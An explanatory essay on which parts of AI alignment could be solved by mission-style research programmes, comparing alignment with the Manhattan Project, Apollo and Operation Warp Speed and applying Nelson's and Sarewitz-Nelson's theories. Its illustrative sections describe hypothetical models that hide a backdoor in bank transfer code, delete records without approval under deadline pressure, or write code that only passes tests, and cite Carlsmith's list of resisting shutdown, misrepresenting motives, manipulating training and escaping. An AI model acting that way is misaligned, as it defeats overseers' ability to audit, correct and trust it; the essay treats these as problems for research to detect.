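# Which parts of AI alignment can be solved by mission-style research programmes

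## What a mission programme is and what AI alignment involves

The American economist Richard Nelson asked, in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its own poorest city districts. Others had already raised the question. The day after the landing in July 1969, the New York Amsterdam News, a leading Black newspaper, wrote "Yesterday, the moon. Tomorrow, maybe us", as Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts. Sylvia Drew, a civil rights lawyer, said the landing proved that the country did whatever it wanted, so if hunger and discrimination went on, it had no commitment to ending them. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, instead looked for the reason in how practical knowledge grows in some fields and stalls in others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) observed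 that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that once killed people, while teaching had still made little progress.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably try to do what they ought to do, including deciding what that is. Several writers want governments to pursue it the way the United States pursued the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. That approach makes sense for problems like reaching the Moon but much less sense for problems like repairing a city, and alignment may include problems of both kinds.

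### Mission programmes and ordinary research funding

A mission programme is a large research effort with one stated goal, concentrated funding and central direction. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues list what those two share with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly: a clear goal with a demanding timetable, a budget large enough to try several approaches at once, a single chain of command, and a committed sponsor in government.

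Warp Speed had all of these. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021. The federal government backed six candidate vaccines at once, knowing that most candidates fail. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, and General Gustave Perna ran the programme and could make most decisions without asking permission. It also stopped within about a year, by which time Slaoui had left and the work had gone back to normal bureaucratic channels.

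By definition, a mission programme has an end point of that kind and someone to use the finished product. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) pointed out that the US government was its own customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket. It also compared the two programmes with federal research on energy technology, a comparison that shows money alone does not make a mission. From 1974 to 2008, energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo ($98 billion) and several times the Manhattan Project ($22 billion). But the government spread that money over 35 years and wanted diverse energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection, goals that sometimes conflicted. The technology also had to find private buyers, who could decline it.

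In ordinary grant funding, researchers propose projects and a funder picks the ones it likes, but nobody directs the work as a whole. Traficonte's *Government Research* groups grants with patents, prizes and tax credits as tools for encouraging innovation. Alignment already has grants of this kind. *The Alignment Project*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offered up to £1 million. The two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas* are very broad: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. A researcher could spend a whole career on either question, and no single result would complete the programme.

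A programme's name doesn't reliably show how it is funded. D'Souza and colleagues do not count the US Cancer Moonshot, which had $1.8 billion spread over seven years, as a mission. They don't mean this as a criticism. Where a problem is less urgent, or the basic science is still missing, a funder does better to try the most promising idea first, learn from it, and pay for the next one only if the first fails. A mission funds several ideas at once, spending more money to save time.

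### Why a trained model may do what nobody intended

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the developer's software has the model repeatedly guess the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, the software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers more likely. By the end, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how people reason and behave, because all of these help it guess.

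The second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and people or other models score the model's answers. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check can score them. The software then adjusts the numbers again so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

Engineers do not write the rules that a finished model follows. Developers choose the text, the examples and the scores, and training adjusts the model's numbers until it does well on them. This causes problems when two different habits earn the same score. For example, a coding model that scores points whenever its program passes a set of tests can learn to write good programs, but it can also learn to write programs that pass those tests and fail at everything else, and both would get the same score. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that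 an AI system's goals need not be the ones its makers specified.

Nobody can fully explain when this happens. Finding out is the first aim of a 2026 call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, reproduced in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Schmidt Sciences asks why safety-trained models still end up with goals "that fail under distribution shift, pressure, or extended interaction". (Distribution shift means circumstances unlike those in training.) The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the failures that would matter most: an AI resisting correction or shut-down, misrepresenting its motives, manipulating its training, or trying to escape from the computers it runs on. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" only if neither its user nor its designer intended the behaviour. A model that helps a criminal as asked is also dangerous, but that is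 a different problem.

### Seven subproblems

Jha and colleagues find that "alignment" refers to at least three ideals: AI that reliably does the tasks people give it, AI that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and AI that does not pursue aims of its own against human interests. For judging what a research programme could achieve, it is more useful to divide alignment by the work someone would have to do, which gives seven subproblems. All seven can be illustrated with an imaginary case in which a developer trains a model to maintain a large bank's software.

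Auditing means testing a model for harmful aims or behaviour that it does not show openly. Suppose a model writes clean code for months but has learned to leave a hidden way into any program that handles large transfers. The auditor has to find this without knowing beforehand whether the model is hiding anything.

Interpretability research uses a model's internal activity to work out what the model is computing. Some of the model's internal numbers rise and fall as it reads the transfer code, and a researcher would like to know whether that pattern represents "this is a payment system" or "nobody will check this file". The answer would help an auditor, though an audit can also be done just by questioning the model and setting traps for it.

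Reliable training makes a model follow a given specification in every situation it meets. A specification is a written or learned statement of how the model should behave. The bank's specification, for example, forbids deleting customer records without a person's approval. If the model obeys in every test but deletes records without approval two days into a long job, when the disk is full and a deadline is close, its training was not reliable.

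Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. Suppose an AI model writes a new 200,000-line payment system for a bank, and no engineer there has time to read it. A manager who approves the code because the model's summary sounds fine has no independent evidence that the summary is accurate.

Assurance is evidence good enough to conclude that a system, or a more capable successor, will behave safely in real use. The bank wants next year's model to change live software at night with nobody watching, and it has a thousand clean test runs from this year's model. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that such runs are weaker evidence than one might hope, because tests can reveal failures but cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent.

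Value choice means deciding what a model's specification should say and who gets to decide it. Suppose a model fixing a bank's accounts software finds signs that the bank has overcharged elderly customers for years. It could tell the manager who set the task, the regulator, the customers or nobody. Better training will make the model follow whichever rule it is given, but someone must first choose the rule. The developer, the bank and the legislature can each claim the right to do so.

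Adoption means getting developers and governments to use safety methods, even when doing so takes extra money or time. The checks delay the bank's model by four months, for example, while a rival is already selling an unchecked one. Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra time and resources that safety requires. In his view, the tax can be above zero, but it must be low enough, given actual competition, that nobody skips the safety work and loses control of a system as a result.

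### Choosing a target and hitting it

Researchers recognised early that value choice is separate from the technical subproblems. Around 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, explained the difference with a story about rockets in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. In the story, a civilisation that learned to fly before it understood calculus or the motion of the planets wants to visit the Moon. Building a rocket that rises without exploding and a cabin that keeps the crew alive is an engineering problem. The civilisation also needs a landing site, and MIRI calls the search for one target selection. Finally, it needs to know how to get from the launch pad to that site. It can't simply aim the rocket at the Moon and light the engines, because the path through space is curved and it has tools only for straight lines.

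The AI counterpart of target selection is deciding what people should use powerful systems for. Alignment theory, in MIRI's sense, is the study of how to direct such a system at any particular goal. MIRI thought the field was still at the "what is calculus?" stage and proposed a first benchmark: programming an immensely powerful computer, with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money, so that it reliably makes as much diamond as possible. MIRI argued that achieving this would complete a large share of the research, since directing a system confidently at some goal is harder than then directing it at a chosen one. Diamond is a convenient test because specifying it as the goal doesn't require settling a moral question.

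MIRI's "alignment" is therefore narrower than the meaning given at the start, which includes choosing the target. Auditing, interpretability, reliable training, scalable oversight and assurance all concern hitting a target or knowing whether one has hit it. Adoption involves neither choosing a target nor hitting one. It is closest to what MIRI calls strategy research, which it likens to making sure that a space race does not end in a nuclear war.

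Technical work is harder to separate from value choices for AI than for rockets. Engineers can specify a landing site as coordinates. MIRI acknowledges that a lander may have to change its target at the last minute, but the new site has coordinates too. A specification for an AI written in ordinary language has gaps that training fills, so the people who run the training make part of the value choice whether they mean to or not. Jha and colleagues make a similar complaint about research papers, where definitions that look purely technical hide disagreements about values.

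### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

The most detailed call came from Samuel Hammond, an economist, in an essay for Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond gave the project five functions:

- bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree safety protocols and slow the race between them;
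- build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside those centres;
- give academics and other outside scientists access to large models so that they can study the insides;
- run a computing platform on which the government can train models for its own use.

Officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the venture and sort AI work into green, orange and red tiers, much as biologists grade laboratories by danger. Companies could do green work freely, and this tier included nearly all existing products. Orange work, such as building a model one step beyond GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best), would require confidential disclosure, safety testing and outside audits. Red work, which covered the largest training runs, would be allowed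 only in the government's own centres.

Hammond had a budget of several billion dollars in mind. For comparison, Hammond used estimates of at most $200 million for training GPT-4 and $24 billion, in 2023 dollars, for the Manhattan Project. D'Souza and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at $37 billion, also in 2023 dollars, which if anything strengthens the case that a government could afford the AI version. Much of the money would go on interpretability, where Hammond saw a market failure because few researchers had access to large models and fewer had the computing power to study them. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, of GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 per cent of what the neuron did.

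The plan is incomplete as a mission programme. It has a funder, a command structure and at least one user, the government, but it lacks a single goal, and Hammond named no result that would mark the project as finished. Of the five functions, the first is closer to regulation than research and the last is procurement. Much of the plan is about adoption, in the sense used above, and it would achieve this by compulsion.

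Other calls for a mission programme are less detailed. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, calls for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" that would put large sums into neglected approaches to alignment. That sounds more like a large grant portfolio than like Los Alamos. *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, an online forum post, proposes that countries jointly develop the scientific theory and the rules that beneficial AI would need, along the lines of the Human Genome Project.

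The most careful sketch of a Manhattan Project for AI alignment is van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), which did not claim that the project was desirable. Van Merwijk imagined a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists, and a shared belief that somebody would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. The scenario also included a rough roadmap for building AGI safely. Van Merwijk thought that no such roadmap existed in 2022, and that forty well-funded top scientists probably could not produce one and carry it out within a few years. Some critics reject the comparison itself. Gibbons (2026), for example, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

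### Projects to build more powerful AI

The same historical names are also used for proposals to develop AGI rather than to make it safe. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, responded that the broader Apollo programme was a better model, but they also wanted the United States to lead in AGI. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks had warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI could backfire. They were arguing against this kind of project, not against a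 safety programme.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, belongs to neither group. It aims to speed up science with AI. The South China Morning Post (2025) quoted and disputed the order's description of it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion and, as in grant funding, chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (The Next Web, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

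A project to build AGI would need alignment research but might not produce any. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what to do if the US government took over AGI development, and its first priority is to keep checking whether the project is on track to solve alignment. Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, because there would be no other way to learn what such models do years before they reach the market. The same training runs would serve both safety research and the race for stronger AI, and a government that cared mostly about the race could keep calling the programme a safety project.

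## Why research solves some problems and not others

Nelson accepted that too little spending sometimes explains slow progress on a problem, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Drug companies have neglected certain tropical diseases because they expect little profit from poor countries, and governments have paid for little of the missing research. However, by 2002 researchers had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer, even though a cure for either of the latter would have been hugely profitable. Nelson wanted to know why some problems were so much easier to learn about than others.

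### Learning by trying things out

Nelson used "know-how" for everything people have learned about meeting their wants, and took a heart operation as the main example. The surgeon and the anaesthetist have manual skills they cannot fully put into words. They also rely on textbooks, on drugs and machines that other people designed, and on some understanding of why the procedure works.

Part of this know-how is physical technology, which resembles a recipe in that it specifies what to do, in what order and with what materials. The rest is social technology, the ways people divide up a job and coordinate their work. In the operating theatre, the drug that keeps the patient unconscious is physical technology, while the way several people coordinate so that each does the right thing at the right moment is social technology. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Nelson thought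 engineers had made the internet very powerful as a physical technology, but people still had no very effective way of managing it.

Know-how grows as people try many variations and others copy the ones that work better. Science narrows the search, but even good engineers try designs they don't fully understand and have to learn from experience whether they work. Progress therefore depends on how much people can learn from each attempt, and Nelson identified several things that help them learn.

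One is sharp and reliable feedback. If a change makes something better, people need to find out soon and without much argument. Breast cancer research had poor feedback, because doctors kept disputing which treatments worked.

A problem is also easier to solve if people can isolate a technique and repeat it. Sailors prevented scurvy with lime juice long before anyone knew about vitamins, because almost anyone can follow the instruction "drink lime juice" correctly. "Manage your staff well" is much harder to follow. Researchers have studied whether firms benefit from quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to improve their own work. They struggled to identify a quality circle's essential parts, so they could not be sure which firms had one. They also struggled to separate its effects from those of everything else happening in the firm.

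Laboratory results must hold in practice too. An aircraft designer can put a model in a wind tunnel and learn cheaply how the real aircraft is likely to behave. This works only if the finished design can withstand whatever varies outside the laboratory, or be shielded from it. Most medicines meet this condition, with a few warnings on the label about what not to take with them. Teaching methods that work in an experimental school have usually been hard to repeat elsewhere.

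Nelson's later paper, *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning*, uses a simple model that helps explain why a result may not carry over. An explorer repeatedly chooses among paths towards a goal. Each path has a score for how close it gets and several characteristics, only some of which the explorer can see in advance. The explorer notices that paths through woods score well and keeps choosing them. But a path scores well because it passes a lake, and woodland paths happen to pass lakes more often.

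As an invented example of what can go wrong, suppose paths that pass a lake score 10 and all others score 2. If 70 per cent of woodland paths pass a lake, choosing the woods scores 7.6 on average. Choosing open fields, where only 20 per cent of paths do, scores 3.6. The explorer's theory works well here, although it is wrong. In a country whose woods have no lakes, following the same theory scores 2.

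Doctors of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries were in a similar position when they blamed epidemics on foul air. Cleaning up the cities did help prevent disease, so the theory led to good policy. But nobody could have learned from it that cholera spreads through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Researchers needed microscopes and careful experiments to find that out. An AI developer whose training method produces good behaviour in tests is also in the explorer's position, and needs to know whether the method depends on something that will be missing in real use.

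### How experiments help to create a science

Nelson and the economist Edward Wolff found in 1997 that industries that draw on strong sciences tend to advance faster. The usual explanation is that the science causes the progress. Nelson thought this was partly right, but it doesn't explain why some fields have a strong science and others don't.

Nelson proposed that the influence also runs the other way. When people can vary a technique under controlled conditions and see clearly what happens, they collect reliable findings. Those findings build up into a science, which researchers can then use to design better experiments. The transistor, for example, gave researchers in the new field of materials science interesting puzzles and gave funders a reason to support them. There are exceptions, such as radio, which grew out of physics that nobody had pursued for that purpose, and astronomy, which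 developed as a science even though astronomers cannot experiment on stars. The correlation alone cannot show which direction matters more, and Nelson called the whole account very preliminary.

If Nelson is right, spending heavily on practical work is unlikely to succeed where understanding is weak, but funding basic science may not help much either. Researchers who can't run clean experiments on the thing they care about may switch to something simpler that they can measure. Nelson suspected that fellow economists had done this, gaining precision by studying situations far simpler than real economies and so learning little of use for policy. Alignment researchers who study small models in artificial settings run the same risk.

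Social technologies are especially hard to experiment on. People differ, they have to be willing to cooperate, and no two groups carry out an instruction in quite the same way, so it is hard to say exactly what an experiment tested. One solution is to replace the social technology with a physical one, as factory owners did when they broke jobs into fixed routines and then handed many of them to machines, which engineers could test and redesign. People will accept only so much of this, though. Schools would be easier to study if disruptive children had to take drugs and parents went to jail when their children skipped class, but most people would prefer a harder research problem to those measures.

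### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, published three rules in *Nature* for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules, using vaccination as the main example.

The first rule is that the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so a nurse who knows little immunology can use it successfully. It works even in the American health system, which Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". Advice to eat healthily is different because its benefit also depends on what shops sell, what people can afford and what they are used to eating.

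The second rule requires fairly uncontroversial criteria for judging the effects. If vaccinated children rarely catch a disease that unvaccinated children often catch, most people will accept that the vaccine works. Doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can then coordinate around it. People have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds since the beginning. Sarewitz and Nelson argue that this opposition has not stopped long-term progress, partly because the benefits are hard to dispute and partly because better vaccines have addressed complaints about risk.

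The third rule in *Three rules for technological fixes* is that research contributes most when it improves an existing technical core, meaning a working, standardised technique that can be improved step by step. People developed the first vaccine more than two centuries ago from folk wisdom and trial, without much theory, and this gave later researchers something definite to improve. The paper contrasts vaccines, which work everywhere, with reading lessons, where the best method depends heavily on the setting and researchers have reached no consensus.

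The third rule bears on an old argument about medical research. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes a continuing struggle over the budget of the US National Institutes of Health. Members of Congress and patients' lobbies want programmes to find treatments for particular diseases. Many biomedical scientists reply that finding a treatment is nearly impossible until someone understands the disease. Lime juice and the first vaccine are evidence against the strongest version of the scientists' claim, though both were lucky cases in which a simple substance happened to work.

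When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson want funders to describe research on it as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches, which may succeed only in the long term and may well fail. They object to promising a solution in the short or medium term, not to government funding of the research.

The rules can be applied too strictly. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard device to improve. A technology that meets all three rules can still fail, because nobody can fully predict how an invention will develop.

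Almudi and colleagues therefore treat each rule as a matter of degree. Experts give a technology three scores between 0 and 1, one for each rule, and a function combines these into one number for how promising the technology is. The function must never fall when a score rises, must treat the three rules equally, and must give 0 if any score is 0. Multiplying the scores meets these requirements. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a product of only 0.08.

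The requirement about zeros, which they call a veto, would have ruled out Volta's battery. It is therefore better advice for a government about to commit billions to one goal than for a funder of small grants, who can afford some long shots.

### Disagreements about values and ways around them

Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule works only if people can agree on what counts as success. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, thought that in social policy they generally cannot. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that scientists and engineers usually solve. They argued that in a society whose members hold different values, there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so a policy cannot simply be correct or incorrect. Suppose a city is choosing a route for a new motorway. Engineers can calculate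 the travel time for each route, but not how many minutes saved would justify demolishing a street of old houses. Commuters and residents will give different answers to that question because they value the time and the houses differently.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and coined the phrase "technological fix", had been more hopeful. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are harder than the Manhattan Project was once President Roosevelt had decided on it, because so many people have to change their behaviour. But he thought the right invention could reduce how much they had to change. An intrauterine device, for example, takes one decision instead of the daily motivation that a contraceptive pill requires. Safer cars protect people who continue to drive drunk. Nuclear-powered desalination plants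 would let Californians keep their lawns and swimming pools despite water shortages, so nobody would need to persuade them to use less water.

The water example answers Rittel and Webber well, although it predates their paper. People who disagree about whether lawns are wasteful can still agree that more fresh water would be useful, and they can measure the amount in litres and the cost in dollars. Desalination would make their disagreement matter less without resolving it.

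Weinberg expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but this did not happen. Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule gave reason to doubt it at the time, because nobody could yet produce desalinated water at a price farmers would pay. Weinberg's most provocative example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a technological fix for war because it made a large war irrational. He admitted that the resulting peace was fragile. The bomb fits the second rule poorly, because there was no agreed way to tell whether it had made the world safer.

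In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, Johnston (2018) reads Weinberg as hinting that engineers could eventually replace social scientists as society's problem-solvers. Weinberg is more modest by the end of his essay. He concedes that technological fixes are often temporary, that they create new problems, and that putting one into effect takes "a positive social action". But he thought technology could give reformers more options and more time.

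Rittel and Webber's theory leaves gaps too. Hardly anyone opposed curing breast cancer, so conflicting values do not explain why progress was slow. Nelson's theory does, because doctors could not get clear evidence about treatments. A single problem can also have both wicked and tame parts. Researchers can test whether a vaccine prevents measles, but not whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children.

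### Who has to use the result

A fix usually requires social action to get someone to use it. The Manhattan Project and Apollo avoided this difficulty because the government was its own customer. Foray and colleagues see this as a large part of why the two projects are poor models for most social challenges. With most other problems, the people who decide whether to use a new technology have paid for little or none of the research. For example, a government can fund a better heating system, but millions of landlords and homeowners decide whether to install it.

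Foray and colleagues give other reasons. A problem like climate change has no single end point, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did, and needs decades of improvement across many technologies. New energy technologies also have to compete with existing ones backed by powerful economic interests. The federal government paid for all the research on the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas progress on most social challenges also needs private investment.

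Nelson's *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* likewise uses global warming as a prime example of a problem where people badly need new technology but have found it hard to develop. A central idea in the essay is the innovation system, the network of firms, universities, public bodies and rules through which new techniques develop and spread. A weakness anywhere in the network can hold up a technique that works well in the laboratory.

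Public research programmes can still be useful when the user is someone other than the funder. American agricultural research has mainly served private farmers, and field trials of new methods gave them evidence about what worked. Foray and colleagues recommend demonstration projects for the same reason, along with stable funding and policies that increase demand. They cite work by Reinhilde Veugelers suggesting that research subsidies will do little to encourage firms to adopt clean technology while the future price of carbon emissions is very uncertain. They also warn against letting users control a programme, because established firms tend to steer public money towards small improvements in technology they already have. An alignment programme run by the leading AI companies would face the same danger.

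The economist Mariana Mazzucato draws a very different lesson from Apollo. Her book *Mission Economy* argues that governments could solve problems such as poverty, dementia and climate change by applying Apollo's methods, according to Kay (2021) in *Book Review*. The success of past missions is weak support for this, because governments did not choose those missions at random. Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, said that the government had to identify such problems as worth solving and as solvable before attacking them. Success on problems chosen for being solvable is little evidence of how well the same methods would work on others.

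### Five conditions for a mission programme

These theories explain different kinds of failure. Nelson's is mainly about what people can learn from experiments, Rittel and Webber's is about conflicting values, and Foray and colleagues' is about users who may not want the result. Together they suggest five conditions that make a mission programme more likely to succeed, though none of these authors proposed this combination.

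| Condition | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An embodied fix | The product does most of the work itself, even when its users are not experts | Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule, with support from Weinberg |
| An agreed measure of success | People with different interests accept the same evidence that the product works | Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule; Rittel and Webber explain why it can fail |
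| An existing technical core | Researchers have a working, standardised technique to improve | Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule |
| Quick tests whose results hold in practice | Researchers soon learn whether a change helped, and the answer is still right outside the laboratory | Nelson |
| A user willing to adopt the result | Whoever decides whether to use the product wants it enough to pay its costs | Foray and colleagues |

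Vaccination meets all five fairly well. Its weakest point is probably the willing user, since parents can refuse.

Like the three rules in Almudi and colleagues' version, the five conditions are matters of degree. A test that takes a day is better than one that takes a year, and a measure that nine experts in ten accept is better than one that splits them evenly. The veto is a useful warning, since federal energy research had plenty of money but no guaranteed buyer. But there is no good reason to think the five conditions matter equally. They also overlap, because a quick test is of little use if people reject what it measures.

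The conditions are also easier to apply to solved problems than to unsolved ones. Nelson and the others developed their theories partly by looking back at cases whose outcomes they knew, so it is unsurprising that vaccination fits. Weinberg knew more than almost anyone about nuclear engineering, but he was still far too confident about desalination.

A problem that fails a condition now may meet it later. Research can bring this about, as when microscopes allowed doctors to tell one infection from another, or when Volta built a battery that other people could improve. Governments can also do so by buying the product themselves, requiring companies to use it, or getting rival groups to accept a common standard.

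It often takes some investigation to find out whether a problem needs research or political action. People may lack an agreed measure because nobody has invented a good instrument, which is a research problem, or because they want different things, which is a political one. Either approach might also help when people are unwilling to use a solution. If an AI developer skips safety checks because they take four months, researchers might find a way to do them in four days, or a legislature might require every developer to do them. If the technical core is missing, a government can still pay people to look for one, as long as it does not promise a date.

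## Programmes that reached their goal: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the genome and Covid-19 vaccines

Four large programmes promised a date and met it or came close. In August 1944 General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, told the US Army's chief of staff to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. An American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. NASA landed two men on the Moon five months before President Kennedy's deadline. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and Operation Warp Speed had its first vaccine in use in December 2020, a few weeks ahead of schedule. Each programme started with much of the hard work already done, and none achieved everything people had hoped for.

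### The atomic bomb

By the time the army took over the bomb project in 1942, physicists had done most of the physics. Martin and Halina count about fifty years of atomic and nuclear research behind the project in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Physicists knew that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, and that the split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode. The remaining problems were mostly engineering ones, such as how to make the material and how to bring it together fast enough.

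The budget supports this view. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.9 billion that the government had spent by the end of 1945. About 80 per cent went on plants for making the explosive material, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

But Martin and Halina slightly overstate how settled the science was. Gosling (2010) notes in an official history, *The Manhattan Project*, that laboratories had yet to confirm many basic ideas in nuclear physics and chemistry. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants on 1 December 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first nuclear chain reaction. A committee had estimated in 1941 that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and in 1943 Oppenheimer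 warned that bombs would take three times as much material as previously estimated. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb but did not know how much material it needed, which determined how big the factories had to be.

The material was hard to make because uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1 per cent heavier. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four ways round this:

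- **Gaseous diffusion:** pump a uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes, which lighter molecules pass slightly more easily, and repeat this many times.
- **Electromagnetic separation:** send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- **Centrifuges:** spin the gas very fast, so that the heavier molecules move outwards.
- **Plutonium:** use a nuclear reactor to turn plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that can also explode and that chemists can separate out.

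They could not tell which would work first, so they recommended pushing ahead with all four. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and sent the other three straight to full-scale construction without pilot plants. This saved time but caused a lot of trouble. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted its magnets. Builders were also putting up a half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it.

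No single method of enriching uranium was good enough. In 1944 Groves added another, thermal diffusion. A government committee had dismissed it in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it with the Navy's support. By early 1945 the plants were working in sequence. Thermal and gaseous diffusion enriched the uranium a little, and the electromagnetic plant then enriched it to the level needed for a bomb.

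Having both uranium and plutonium also helped when a bomb design failed. Scientists at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun barrel. They abandoned the idea in July 1944 because plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that would start the reaction too early and melt the pieces before they met. They turned to implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The uranium bomb kept the simpler gun design, and its makers were confident enough to use it without a full test.

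The project's goal throughout was to build a bomb in time for use in the Second World War. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, and Gosling puts the cost at $2.2 billion, slightly more than Wellerstein's figure. The military was such a willing customer that aircrews began practising with dummy bombs in September 1944, before Los Alamos had finished either design. Martin and Halina point out that after the test explosion in the desert, everyone on the project knew it had worked.

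Their essay replies to people who want a Manhattan Project to build powerful AI, and it lists other advantages the original project had that would be hard to repeat. Refugees from Europe had brought many of the world's best physicists to one country, a rich state paid almost without limit, and the scientists were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. The point about money is out of date, since technology companies now spend more on AI each year than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. The point about a clear test still holds, and it applies to alignment too, because there is no agreed experiment that would show a model's alignment as plainly as the desert test showed that the bomb worked.

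### The Moon landing

When Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, NASA had studied a Moon landing enough to think it feasible but had not decided how to get there. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* describes Apollo as much more an engineering project than a scientific one, although it needed big advances in rockets, heat-resistant materials and computers. Kennedy's goal specified what would count as success, which was landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade ended.

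NASA considered three ways to reach the Moon. One enormous rocket could fly there directly. Smaller rockets could carry parts into Earth orbit, where astronauts would assemble them. Or a spacecraft could fly to lunar orbit and send down a small lander, which would later return and dock with it. The bomb project had built several kinds of plant because it could not choose between them, but NASA chose by comparing plans on paper. It rejected the enormous rocket because developing it would take too long, and chose lunar orbit because it saved the most weight. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that the plan was risky, but Kennedy sided with NASA.

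The fixed deadline helped NASA to rule out options, and staged testing helped it to find problems early. At first, scientists knew so little about the Moon's surface that some worried astronauts would sink into it. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) counts 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years. The Ranger craft took close-up photographs before crashing, the Surveyors showed that a landing was possible, and the Lunar Orbiters mapped potential sites. Meanwhile, astronauts flew alone in the Mercury programme and then in pairs in Gemini, where they practised meeting and docking in orbit, which the chosen route to the Moon required.

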